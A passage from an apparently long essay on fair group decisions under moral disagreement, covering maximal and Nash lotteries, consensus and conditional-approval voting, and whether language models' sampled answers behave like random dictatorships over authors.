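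In the 98% example, a coin toss between no limit and a ban is worth 0.5 to everyone in the large camps. If they value the 14-day limit at less than that, the coin toss beats it by 98 to 2, so the limit no longer wins for certain. If they value it at 0.5 or more, no lottery can beat it. Suppose a lottery picks no limit with probability n, the 14-day limit with probability l and the ban with probability b, and the large camps value the 14-day limit at t. Both large camps prefer the lottery to the limit only if n + tl > t and b + tl > t. Adding these gives 1 − l > 2t(1 − l), which is possible only if t is less than one half. Otherwise at most one large camp prefers the lottery, and the limit beats it with at least 51%. The method can therefore distinguish a tolerable compromise from a poor one, which rankings can't do.

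The method is still majoritarian, which can count against a compromise in the ventilator case. Suppose each camp values its own favourite at 1, M at 0.4 and the other camps' favourites at 0. All three camps then prefer M to random dictatorship, which is worth only 1/3 to them. But a coin toss between S and Y is worth 1/2 to the survival and youth camps and 0 to the draw camp, so it beats M by two to one. The method therefore cannot select M with certainty.

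It is also unclear whether maximal lottery-lotteries always exist. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant conjectures that they do but reports that he and Sam Eisenstat could not prove it. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't settle the question because it covers games with finitely many choices, and there are infinitely many lotteries. Some infinite games have no optimal strategy, such as one in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Related theorems cover many infinite games whose payoffs change smoothly, but here a tiny change in a lottery can flip a person's vote and make the payoff jump. A commenter proposed a proof but later doubted a crucial step.

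In practice, a group could avoid the problem by allowing only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of, say, 1/20. That leaves a finite game, which must have a solution. Garrabrant computed two such approximations for three voters and three candidates. The first gave the candidates probabilities of 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323, and the second gave 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320. The closeness of these results is slight evidence that finer approximations converge.

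A later post, *Geometrically Maximal Lottery Lotteries Exist*, proves existence under a different definition of when one lottery beats another. A comment on the post points out that the new definition amounts to Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of people's expected utilities. It isn't majoritarian, because an option can be the favourite of more than half the voters and still not win for certain. In a sequel, lorxus, who wrote the post, acknowledges that the result is not quite about the original proposal and adds that Garrabrant came to believe that maximal lottery-lotteries are not population-consistent. If so, the original proposal fails two of the three conditions that single out maximal lotteries, because it also deliberately gives up always electing the Condorcet winner.

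### Differences between subgroups

A different objection concerns groups whose make-up is uncertain or changes over time. It comes from work on comparing language models, where the options are the models themselves and the votes are people's judgements about which of two answers is better. (Maximal lotteries also have a possible use in training models, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose as an alternative to RLHF.)

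*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in who votes can drastically change a maximal lottery. In its example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish-speaking users have the same margins except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which makes a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%. Under random dictatorship, moving 2% of the votes from one group to the other can't change any model's probability by more than two percentage points.

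Real users differ in this way. Khalaf and colleagues used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two randomly drawn groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time about which model was better. Most of these disagreements were between English and other languages, such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. The maximal lottery for the combined votes gave all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on average but much worse in some languages.

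The robust lottery, an alternative to the maximal lottery, maximises the worst average margin over a range of possible populations. A setting ρ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the total weight can move from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1 any mix of groups is possible, including a single group, so the robust lottery maximises the average margin in whichever group likes it least.

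On LMArena, the fully robust lottery spread its probability over four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues set aside a fifth of the votes for testing, both on LMArena and on HUMAINE, a dataset in which they grouped people by ethnicity. On both datasets, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The ordinary maximal lottery had partly fitted noise in the LMArena data, and raising ρ reduced the gap between its win rates on the votes used to compute the lottery and on the test votes from about 6% to about 2%.

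Robust lotteries are not population-consistent, but they keep a version of the Condorcet condition. An option gets a probability of 1 if it beats or ties with every other option under every population in the range, and beats each of them under at least one.

Moral compromises find this condition much harder to meet if the groups are the camps themselves. In the ventilator case, M keeps a probability of 1 as long as no more than one sixth of the weight can move, because no camp can then grow beyond half. At ρ = 1, the population could consist entirely of any one of the three camps, and that camp would prefer its own favourite to anything else. The worst case for any lottery is then a population made up of the camp whose favourite has the smallest probability. The best lottery therefore gives S, Y and L one third each and M nothing, which is exactly random dictatorship.

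Full robustness therefore brings back the problem that maximal lotteries solved. It makes sense when a developer doesn't know which group will use a system. A hospital that needs one policy for all its staff and knows how they are divided doesn't have that uncertainty, and the ordinary maximal lottery selects the points system.

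## What happens when there are only two camps?

Maximal lotteries select the compromise in the ventilator case, but not in the original embryo example. There, 55% of people want no limit, 45% want a ban, and everyone ranks the 14-day limit second. Having no limit beats each of the other policies by a margin of 0.1, so the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. Random dictatorship never selects the 14-day limit either, but it gives the smaller camp a 45% chance of a ban.

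### Majority votes with two camps

The points system wins its pairwise votes because any two of the ventilator camps can outvote the third. Two camps with opposite rankings disagree about every pair of options, so the larger camp wins every vote. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must then adopt that camp's favourite, and its method for handling cycles is never used.

Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, call a rule majoritarian if any group of more than half the voters can guarantee that an option of its choice wins. They show that plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, is majoritarian, as is every rule that elects Condorcet winners. In an example from *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a fixed group of 51% of the voters gets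 its way on every decision.

If the two camps are exactly equal, every lottery is maximal. That allows the 14-day limit, but also a ban or a coin toss between the extremes. If one camp has one more voter, its favourite gets a probability of 1.

### Adding an option that nobody wants

The Borda rule doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, but with two camps and three options, it still elects the first choice of any camp with more than half of the voters. In the earlier example of the annotators, "no limit" beats the compromise by an average of 1.1 points to 1.

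Now suppose a fourth policy keeps the same 14-day limit but adds a needless year's delay before each project can start. Both camps rank it third.

| Policy | Points from the 55% camp | Points from the 45% camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 14-day limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14-day limit with delay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ban | 0 | 3 | 1.35 |

The 14-day limit now wins with 2 points, against 1.65 and 1.35 for the two camps' favourites, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three policies and everyone thinks the new one is worse than the plain limit. The Borda rule treats the number of places between two options as a measure of how much better one is than the other. Each camp still ranks the 14-day limit one place below its own favourite, but now ranks it two places above the other camp's favourite instead of one.

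One useless version of the limit raises the share of voters that the larger camp needs from one half to two thirds. With 99 useless versions, the limit would beat a camp of 99%. Adding a policy can also make the limit lose. If the fourth policy is a delayed version of having no limit, which both camps rank just below the original, having no limit beats the limit by 2.1 points to 1.45. So the person who writes the list can decide whether the compromise wins. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries avoid this weakness because both are cloning-consistent.

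The larger camp can also undo the first trick by lying on its ballots. If its members swap the plain and delayed versions of the limit, the option of having no limit wins again, with 1.65 points to 1.55 for the delayed version and 1.45 for the plain one. The smaller camp can retaliate by ranking the plain limit first. Heitzig and colleagues calculate that a group needs about two thirds of the voters to guarantee a win under the Borda rule.

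In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) extend the idea behind Borda scores to two parties choosing from a continuous range. Each party's score for a policy is the share of all possible policies that the party likes no better than that one. The compromise is the policy for which the lower of the two scores is as high as possible. Suppose one party wants the time limit for embryo research to be as short as possible, the other wants it as long as possible, and the limit can be anything from 0 to 28 days. The compromise is 14 days, because it scores one half with both parties and any other limit would score lower with one of them. If the range ran to 60 days, the compromise would be 30.

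The parts of the range need not count equally, either. Echenique and Núñez prove that weighting some parts more heavily can make any efficient policy the compromise, as long as it is neither party's outright favourite. They offer the common scale as a practical convention and say it doesn't resolve the ethical problem of comparing different people's gains.

They also describe a negotiation that leads to their compromise without anyone reporting preferences to an arbitrator. One party proposes a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must pick. In the 28-day example, the party that wants a short limit offers everything from 0 to 14 days. The other party can do no better than accept 14, because any counteroffer must span at least 14 days, and even the range from 14 to 28 would let the first party pick 14.

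### What rankings leave out

A group could adopt a rule that favours middle positions, such as choosing the option whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is highest. That rule would select the 14-day limit here. But it would do so even if both camps thought the limit barely better than their opponents' policy and would much rather toss a coin between the two camps' policies, because the rankings would be the same.

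To do better, a rule needs information about t, the value of the compromise to each person on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. If the rule asks everyone for ratings and chooses the option with the highest average, the larger camp can get its first choice by understating t. Suppose both camps value the 14-day limit at 0.9. If they report this truthfully, the limit wins with an average of 0.9, against 0.55 for no limit and 0.45 for a ban. But if the larger camp rates the limit at 0, its average falls to 0.405 and the option of no limit wins.

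### Can two people reveal how much they value a compromise?

In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) ask whether a better rule could get honest answers. Their example is a couple choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English to Chinese food, and the other has the opposite ranking. They know each other's rankings, but only each person knows how much the English restaurant is worth to them. The other knows only that this value lies between 0 and 1, and how likely each possible value is.

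Call the two values t1 and t2. If both people count equally, choosing either one's favourite produces a total of 1, and choosing the compromise produces t1 + t2. The compromise is therefore efficient when

t1 + t2 > 1.

Börgers and Postl prove that no rule can both make honesty each person's best policy and always make the efficient choice. Their standard of honesty is weaker than strategyproofness, because telling the truth only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the other and assuming that the other is honest.

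A person who asks for a compromise must give something up, or everyone would claim to value compromises highly. Without money, she can only give up some chance of getting her favourite. Suppose that whenever the rule does not select the compromise, it gives the first person's favourite a probability of 1 − t2. By changing her report, the first person can then choose between the compromise, worth t1 to her, and a gamble worth 1 − t2. She prefers the compromise exactly when t1 + t2 is greater than 1, so she has no reason to lie. For the same to hold for the second person, the rule must give that person's favourite a probability of 1 − t1 whenever it does not select the compromise.

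These probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever the compromise is inefficient. If t1 is 0.3 and t2 is 0.4, for example, the first person's favourite needs a probability of 0.6 and the second person's needs 0.7, which makes 1.3. Börgers and Postl show that any other honest and efficient rule would have to assign the same probabilities on average, so it would fail too.

The impossibility is easier to see when one person counts for more. Treat each embryo camp as a single person whose weight is the camp's share. The efficient rule chooses the 14-day limit if 0.55·t1 + 0.45·t2 is greater than 0.55, where t1 and t2 are the limit's value to the larger and smaller camps, and otherwise chooses no limit. It never chooses a ban, so the smaller camp loses nothing by exaggerating and claiming that the limit is worth 1 to it. The rule would then impose the limit on the larger camp even if t1 were only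 0.2.

No honest rule is perfect, but the best one comes very close when the weights are equal. Börgers and Postl allowed each person 80 evenly spaced values and had a computer find the honest rule with the highest expected welfare. If all values are equally likely, this rule loses about 0.015% of expected welfare compared with always choosing efficiently. It makes the wrong choice only in extreme cases, where one person values the compromise at less than about 0.08 and the other values it at nearly 1. In 100 further calculations with different probabilities for the values, the loss never reached 0.025%.

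When the two people have unequal weights, the loss is larger, up to about 5%. The best rule must then sometimes select the favourite of the person with less weight, because otherwise the other person would have no reason to be honest. Whoever designs such a rule also has to know both rankings and how likely each value of the compromise is. The results cover two people, not two large camps whose members may differ.

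### The Nash lottery

The Nash lottery also uses ratings, but it multiplies people's expected utilities instead of adding them. It chooses the probability distribution over options that maximizes this product, with each camp's utility weighted by its size. Heitzig and colleagues adapt it from work on dividing resources fairly, treating probability as the resource.

In the embryo example, let n, c and b be the probabilities of no limit, the 14-day limit and a ban. The larger camp values the 14-day limit at t1 and the smaller camp values it at t2. The Nash lottery maximises

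0.55·ln(n + t1·c) + 0.45·ln(b + t2·c),

which is the logarithm of the weighted product. To find out when it gives the 14-day limit a probability of 1, start there and shift a tiny probability ε to no limit. The larger camp's expected utility rises by a proportion of ε(1 − t1)/t1, and the smaller camp's falls by a proportion of ε. The total changes by

ε × [0.55(1 − t1)/t1 − 0.45] = ε × (0.55/t1 − 1).

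This is an improvement only if t1 is less than 0.55. By the same calculation, shifting probability to the ban is an improvement only if t2 is less than 0.45. The function has a single peak, so if no small shift improves it, no large one does either. The Nash lottery therefore selects the 14-day limit with certainty when each camp values it at or above that camp's share of the group. If both camps value it at the same t, t must be at least 0.55, the larger camp's share.

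Neither camp prefers random dictatorship to the compromise exactly when this condition holds. With k equal camps, the condition becomes the earlier threshold of 1/k.

If both camps value the limit at less than one half, the Nash lottery is the same as random dictatorship. If their value for it, t, is between 0.5 and 0.55, the lottery mixes the limit with the larger camp's favourite. At t = 0.52, for example, the 14-day limit gets a probability of 93.75% and no limit gets 6.25%. The larger camp's expected utility is then 0.55, the same as under random dictatorship, while the smaller camp's rises from 0.45 to 0.4875.

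Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, solve the case of two equal camps. If t1 + t2 is less than 1, the result is a coin toss between the favourites. If it is more than 1, the compromise always gets some probability, so the threshold is the same one Börgers and Postl use. But the Nash lottery is better for a camp that dislikes the compromise. If t1 is 0.4 and t2 is 0.9, the efficient choice is the compromise for certain, which gives the first camp 0.4. The Nash lottery picks the compromise with probability 5/6 and the first camp's favourite with probability 1/6. This gives the first camp 0.5, the same as a coin toss would.

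That protection creates a reason to lie, since a camp can get more of its favourite by pretending to dislike the compromise. Heitzig and Simmons consider the case when both camps value the compromise at more than one half. They find that if both rate it at exactly one half, it wins for certain and neither camp can gain by changing its rating. That is the most natural outcome for two well-informed camps, but not the only stable one. If both rate the compromise at 0, they get a coin toss, and neither can do better by changing its rating alone.

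An honest change of mind can also affect the result strangely. Heitzig and Simmons give an example in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, where one voter rates options A, B and C at 6, 0 and 2, and another rates them at 0, 12 and 9. The Nash lottery gives C, the compromise, a probability of 3/4, A 1/4 and B nothing. If the first voter then raises her rating of A to 12, B's probability jumps from 0 to 1/2. C is now worth only 1/6 as much to her as A, down from 1/3. The two voters' relative values for C therefore add up to less than 1, so C drops out and the lottery becomes a coin toss between A and B.

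### Consensus ballots with a random draw as the threat

Groups that seek consensus usually need a fallback in case they fail to reach it. If the fallback is a majority vote, the 55% who want no limit have no reason to accept the 14-day limit, because they can refuse every proposal and wait for the vote.

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) replace the majority vote with random dictatorship. Everyone fills in two ballots, naming a possible consensus on one and a favourite on the other, which Heitzig and Simmons call the fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, the group adopts it. Otherwise, the group adopts the option on a randomly drawn fall-back ballot.

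In their example, six people in a group of ten favour A, the status quo, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Under majority rule, or if the status quo stays in place until everyone agrees, the six would block C. Under the new method, blocking C gives them a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, which they like less than C. The possibility of a draw is enough to make them accept C, even if no draw takes place. In the embryo example, both camps have a reason to agree if the value each places on the 14-day limit is greater than its share of the group, which is nearly the same condition as for the Nash lottery.

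Heitzig and Simmons prove that voters always do best by naming their true favourite on the fall-back ballot. They also prove that if everyone prefers the same compromise to the draw, and nothing else would be better for everyone, agreeing on it is stable. No voter or coordinated group can gain by backing out. Failure to agree can be stable too, if the consensus ballots are so scattered that no single voter could make them unanimous. The method therefore works best if people can talk before they vote.

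Under the consensus method, two people with equal weight should each agree to the compromise if it is worth more than 0.5 to them, so they will miss a compromise worth 0.4 to one and 0.9 to the other. If all values are equally likely, they adopt half of the efficient compromises, and the average welfare loss is 1/28, or about 3.6%. A coin toss alone would lose about 14%, as would always choosing the compromise. The consensus method loses far more than the 0.015% that Börgers and Postl found for the best honest rule, but its designer doesn't need to know anything about people's values.

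Requiring unanimity is a serious weakness in larger groups. One person who regards any embryo research as killing could trigger the draw for a whole country. In a variant, everyone also rates the options, and a proposed consensus wins if nobody's ratings put it below the draw. Voters then have no reason to lie in their ratings, but those who want the 14-day limit to pass have a reason to name more extreme favourites than they really have, because that makes the draw look worse to everybody else.

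### Conditional approval

Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), which Heitzig and colleagues (2024) analyse, allows agreement among only some of the voters. It builds on a simpler method in which voters mark every option they approve of. One ballot is drawn at random, and whichever of its approved options has the most approvals overall wins.

The simpler method lets people take advantage of each other. Suppose 100 people all approve of the 14-day limit, 55 of them also approve of no limit, and the other 45 also approve of a ban. The 14-day limit is certain to win. If 40 of the 45 withdraw their approval of the 14-day limit, it still has 60 approvals, more than any other option. It now wins only if one of those 60 people's ballots is drawn, and a ban wins if one of the other 40 is drawn. The 40 have gained a 40% chance of getting their favourite, to the detriment of the people who kept cooperating.

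MaxParC prevents this by making approval conditional. Each voter gives each option a number r from 0 to 100, which means "I approve of this option if less than r% of voters don't approve of it." A rating of 100 means unconditional approval, and 0 means no approval. For each option, the method finds the largest group of voters whose conditions can all be met at once. It then draws a ballot as before.

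Suppose all 100 voters rate their favourite at 100, the other camp's favourite at 0 and the 14-day limit at 1. A rating of 1 counts as approval only if less than 1% of voters don't approve. Here everyone approves, so the limit wins for certain. If one voter lowers her rating of the limit to 0, 1% of voters don't approve, so the other 99 stop approving too. The group then returns to a 55% chance of no limit and a 45% chance of a ban. She therefore gains by lowering her rating only if she prefers that lottery to the 14-day limit.

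Higher ratings can make a compromise possible even when some people will never agree to it. Suppose 50 people want no limit, 40 want a ban but could live with a 14-day limit, and 10 will accept only a ban. If the first two groups rate the 14-day limit at 11, all 90 people approve of it despite the 10 refusals. It then has a 90% chance of winning, and a ban has a 10% chance. The 10 keep the influence that random dictatorship would give them, but they can't stop the others from compromising.

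Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how much the camps value the compromise, this kind of agreement is stable even if a group of voters conspires against it. Unlike in the Nash lottery, raising one option's rating in MaxParC can never raise another option's probability. As with consensus ballots, some stable outcomes are worse, such as everyone approving only of their favourite. Groups can use the method for their own polls through vodle, a free web app hosted by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

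Heitzig and colleagues say that no option on the list may violate basic rights, because stubborn voters keep a small chance of getting what they want. They recommend the method for frequent decisions with modest stakes, and a national law on embryo research is not such a decision.

### Simulated voters

To estimate how much groups lose by sharing power this way, Heitzig and colleagues simulated over 2.5 million group decisions under ten voting methods. They varied the number of voters and options, the pattern of preferences and people's attitudes to risk. Some simulated voters were honest, some followed rules of thumb, and others voted strategically, alone or in coordinated groups. The groups held opinion polls before voting and could adjust their ballots afterwards.

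On a scale where each voter's least preferred option counts as 0% and their favourite as 100%, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality voting and three other majoritarian methods. It was 61% under MaxParC, the Nash lottery and a simple rule that elects Condorcet winners, and 57% under random dictatorship. MaxParC relied on chance less than the Nash lottery did. Its most likely option had an average probability of 69%, compared with 56% for the Nash lottery. It also gave one option a 100% chance of winning in 19% of cases, compared with 11%.

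The averages hide large differences between voters. In more than three quarters of the decisions, choosing the option with the highest total rating left the worst-off voter far behind the average one, by at least seven times the difference in average utility between this method and MaxParC. The results also depended on the pattern of preferences. When voters and options were points in a space and people disliked distant options disproportionately, a central option often won majority votes, so the majoritarian methods did well. MaxParC should have its greatest advantage when there are two camps with a good compromise between them, but most of the simulated groups did not fit that description.

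### An experiment with real money

Heitzig and colleagues also tested whether people would choose such a method for themselves. In spring 2021, 616 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, completed an experiment in groups of five. In each round, a group chose one of five ways to distribute points, worth one cent each, among its members. One option favoured three of the five, two favoured members of the minority, and two were compromises with more equal payments. The groups changed every round, and simulated players filled empty places in about half of the rounds.

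Participants used plurality voting for eight rounds and MaxParC for eight. They then chose between them for the last two rounds, and 32% chose MaxParC. If everyone had been rational and self-interested, 44.8% would have chosen it. Average earnings were nearly the same under both methods, at 36.3 points per round for plurality voting and 35.5 for MaxParC. Over 68% of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair, but those who found it difficult were more likely to choose plurality voting. More risk-averse people were less likely to choose plurality voting, the opposite of what the researchers expected, even though MaxParC is the method that uses chance.

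The experiment gave each participant a fixed level of advantage, which determined how often they belonged to the majority. Participants with a higher level were more likely to choose plurality voting, which is reasonable for someone who expects to stay in the majority. The 55% who want no limit on embryo research are certain to get their favourite under majority rule, and no compromise can be worth more to them. They would have a selfish reason to accept a method like MaxParC only if they expected to be in the minority on other questions, or if they had to choose the method before they knew which camp was larger.

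## Do language models' sampled answers follow this pattern?

If a language model works as a mixture over authors who each argue for a first choice, it should never recommend the points system, M, for the last ventilator. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, loosely fit the description of a mixture, but the assistants that developers build from them fit it badly because they tend to give the same answer every time.

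### When a mixture is a random dictatorship

An author's weight depends on the prompt, the text that a model has to continue. With a prompt q, the earlier mixture formula becomes

p(y | q) = Σ w(a | q) · p(y | a, q), summed over all authors a,

where w(a | q) is the weight of author a given the prompt, and p(y | a, q) is the chance that this author would answer y.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains why a base model should behave roughly like this. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to whatever comes next in its training text. With enough text and perfect training, the model's probabilities would match how often people continue a passage in each way. Sampling an answer would then amount to drawing a speaker who might have written the passage, then drawing something that speaker would say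 next.

The mixture is a random dictatorship over a population if

- a single author supplies the whole answer,
- every author states a first choice, and
- each camp's weight equals its share of the population.

No choice of weights gives M a probability above zero, so a model can produce M only if an answer combines several authors' views or if some authors recommend something other than their favourite.

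### Volume of text and wording of the prompt

A base model's weights depend on how much people write, not on how many people there are. The wording of the prompt also shifts the weights, because it is evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule, w(a | q) is proportional to the author's overall weight times the chance that this author would have written q. Suppose 45% of a population wants a ban on embryo research and 55% wants no limit, both camps write equal amounts per person, and the prompt calls the embryo an "unborn child". If 60% of the ban's supporters would use that phrase but only 10% of its opponents would, the ban's weight is

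(0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 83%.

A neutral wording would have left it at 45%. The same model can therefore act as a different random dictatorship depending on how each user phrases the question.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its answers match the spread of views in a chosen population. A base model won't necessarily meet this standard. Kang and colleagues note that its answers approximate those of people in general only if its training text is representative of them.

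### Keeping to one author

As Andreas noted, a model's earlier words constrain its later ones. Suppose a model starts with weights of 55% for no limit and 45% for a ban, and its first sentence is one that opponents of limits write nine times as often as supporters of a ban. The weight on no limit rises to 92%, and a second sentence like that raises it to 99%.

Kang and colleagues report, though, that base models may lose track of a speaker's state of mind over a long conversation. If a model switches authors between issues, it can recommend a package that nobody wanted, as separate draws for each issue do. This is unlikely in a short answer to a single question.

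A language model imitates a newly sampled author in each run. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits, such as age and political party, describe many different people, so two runs with the same description can produce conflicting opinions even when the model makes no error.

### Temperature

A setting called temperature lets developers and users change how varied a model's answers are. Applied to whole answers, a temperature of T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the differences between probabilities, and temperatures above 1 reduce them.

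Suppose the survival, youth and draw camps have 40%, 35% and 25% of the weight:

| Temperature | S | Y | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

M stays at zero because zero raised to any positive power is zero. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one, so the model behaves like plurality voting, which also ignores compromises.

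Temperature matters more for a compromise that a few people rank first. In the example where 49% most want no limit, 2% the 14-day limit and 49% a ban, the chance of sampling the 14-day limit is 2% at a temperature of 1, less than 0.1% at 0.5 and about 9% at 2.

Language models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and apply temperature to each choice. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that this usually gives a different result from using temperature to rescale the probabilities of complete answers once.

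The difference can change which camp wins. Suppose that answers for S begin "Patients with the best odds", answers for Y begin "The youngest patient", and answers for L begin "The hospital should draw lots". With the weights above, the first word is "The" with probability 60%, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with "The". The most likely second word is then "youngest", so the model recommends Y every time, although S has the most support. Greedy decoding therefore only approximates plurality voting. Sampling word by word at a temperature of 0.5 also favors Y, giving S 31%, Y 46% and L 23%.

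Raising the temperature can make answers less varied, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy language model. This can happen when a common first word leads to many different answers and a rare one leads to only one, because a higher temperature makes the rare word more likely.

An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under either method. But language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so "never" can only mean "hardly ever" for a real model.

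### Authors who recommend a compromise

People often write on behalf of others. A mediator proposes terms that both sides might accept, a judge applies a law she would not have passed, and a hospital committee publishes a policy that none of its members liked best. If committee reports have 10% of the weight and all recommend the points system (M), a sampled answer has a 10% chance of recommending M, even if nobody in the population ranks it first.

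The formula still holds, but the model is now a random dictatorship over documents, and some documents recommend positions that are nobody's first choice. The prompt makes a large difference. A request to draft a hospital policy resembles the opening of a committee report, so it should produce M more often than a request for a personal opinion.

### Averaging and multiplying

A model might also blend two authors' views within one answer. A mixture averages the authors' probabilities, but a model could come closer to multiplying them. Suppose two authors would answer the embryo question with these probabilities:

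| | No limit | 14-day limit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Author 2 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The geometric mean multiplies the two authors' probabilities for an option and takes the square root. This gives 0.28 for the 14-day limit and √(0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.12, for each extreme. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the 14-day limit a probability of 54%. Multiplying favours an answer that neither author would rule out, whereas averaging favours one that at least one author is likely to give.

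Multiplying the authors' probabilities can turn a slight willingness to compromise into a substantial chance. If each author gave the 14-day limit 5% and the other side's favourite 0.1%, averaging would still give the limit 5%, but the rescaled geometric mean would give it about 45%. But if even one author would never recommend the limit, its geometric mean is zero.

There is some reason to think models could do this. A language model adds up many contributions to a score for each possible next token, then exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so if traces of both authors contribute at once, the result may look more like a product than an average. Training works against this, because averaging better predicts a collection of documents that each have one author. Experiments would be needed to measure how much blending remains.

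### How closely base models match people

Base models reproduce much of the variety in human writing. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with the assistants built from them, using five collections of conversations. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability per token as their own replies, while the assistants assigned their own replies a much higher probability than human ones. This suggests the assistants draw on a narrower range of speakers.

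Sampled answers match surveys much less closely. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, put 59 questions from a 2019 American survey on economic issues to three base models and their assistant versions. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four categories. On average, 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have had to change category to match the human results, compared with 37% to 46% for the assistants. For an even split across the four categories, the figure would have been 27%. The base models therefore matched the exact shares hardly better than an even split would have, although their errors tended to fall in neighbouring categories.

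*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with 20 datasets that include moral dilemmas. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution perfectly and 0 if it does no better than an even split across the answers. Hu and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the base models, the best of which scored 15.9.

These results are evidence against treating a base model's weights as population shares. They are less informative about compromises, which should have no chance of being selected under any weights. The survey categories also measure how far someone agrees with a statement, so a middle category may not be anyone's second choice.

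Even for a base model, how much the answers vary depends on the prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that prompting alone could make base models' answers converge as an assistant's do. This is consistent with the mixture formula, because a prompt that looks like the start of a conversation with a helpful assistant shifts the weight to authors who write like an assistant, and their answers may all be much alike.

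### Assistants that repeat themselves

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how this changes a model's positions in *Value Drifts*, using 550 questions about values and five answers to each. Training a small Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT-style systems raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on a different set of examples raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the share supporting immigration by 15. So a comparatively small set of examples can override the weights that came from the original text.

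Kang and colleagues argue that a mixture over people is no longer a simple description of an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common hypothesis that later training instead builds one character from fragments of many speakers. If so, the character's favourite position need not be any author's favourite, so an assistant could favour a compromise. It would then probably recommend that compromise nearly every time, whereas a lottery would spread its answers across different positions.

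In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show that assistants carry out a lottery poorly even on request. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. Base models from three other families also made errors on similar tasks, but these errors were smaller than those of their assistant versions.

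The same thing happened with opinions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each combination of a person's description and a survey question 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. Raising the temperature could not fix this kind of failure. In some of the lottery tasks, the most likely answer was over a million times as likely as the next, so restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

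Yet the model had usable information about how people disagree. Its direct estimates of the percentages for a survey question were more than twice as close to the human results as the combined answers of simulated people were. A developer who wanted a random dictatorship could therefore ask an assistant for the percentages and make the draw with a random number generator.

### Moral questions that divide people

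Several studies have sampled assistants repeatedly on moral questions and compared the spread of their answers with that of human answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model answered the set 60 times at a temperature of 1. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the rates for eight models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option.

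The pattern is similar with medical dilemmas written to have no obvious answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 such cases to 25 physicians and gave each case ten times to each of 12 models. The physicians typically split about 18 to 7 on a case. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' answers did not tend to vary more on cases that divided the physicians more, as they would have if drawn by lottery from the physicians' first choices.

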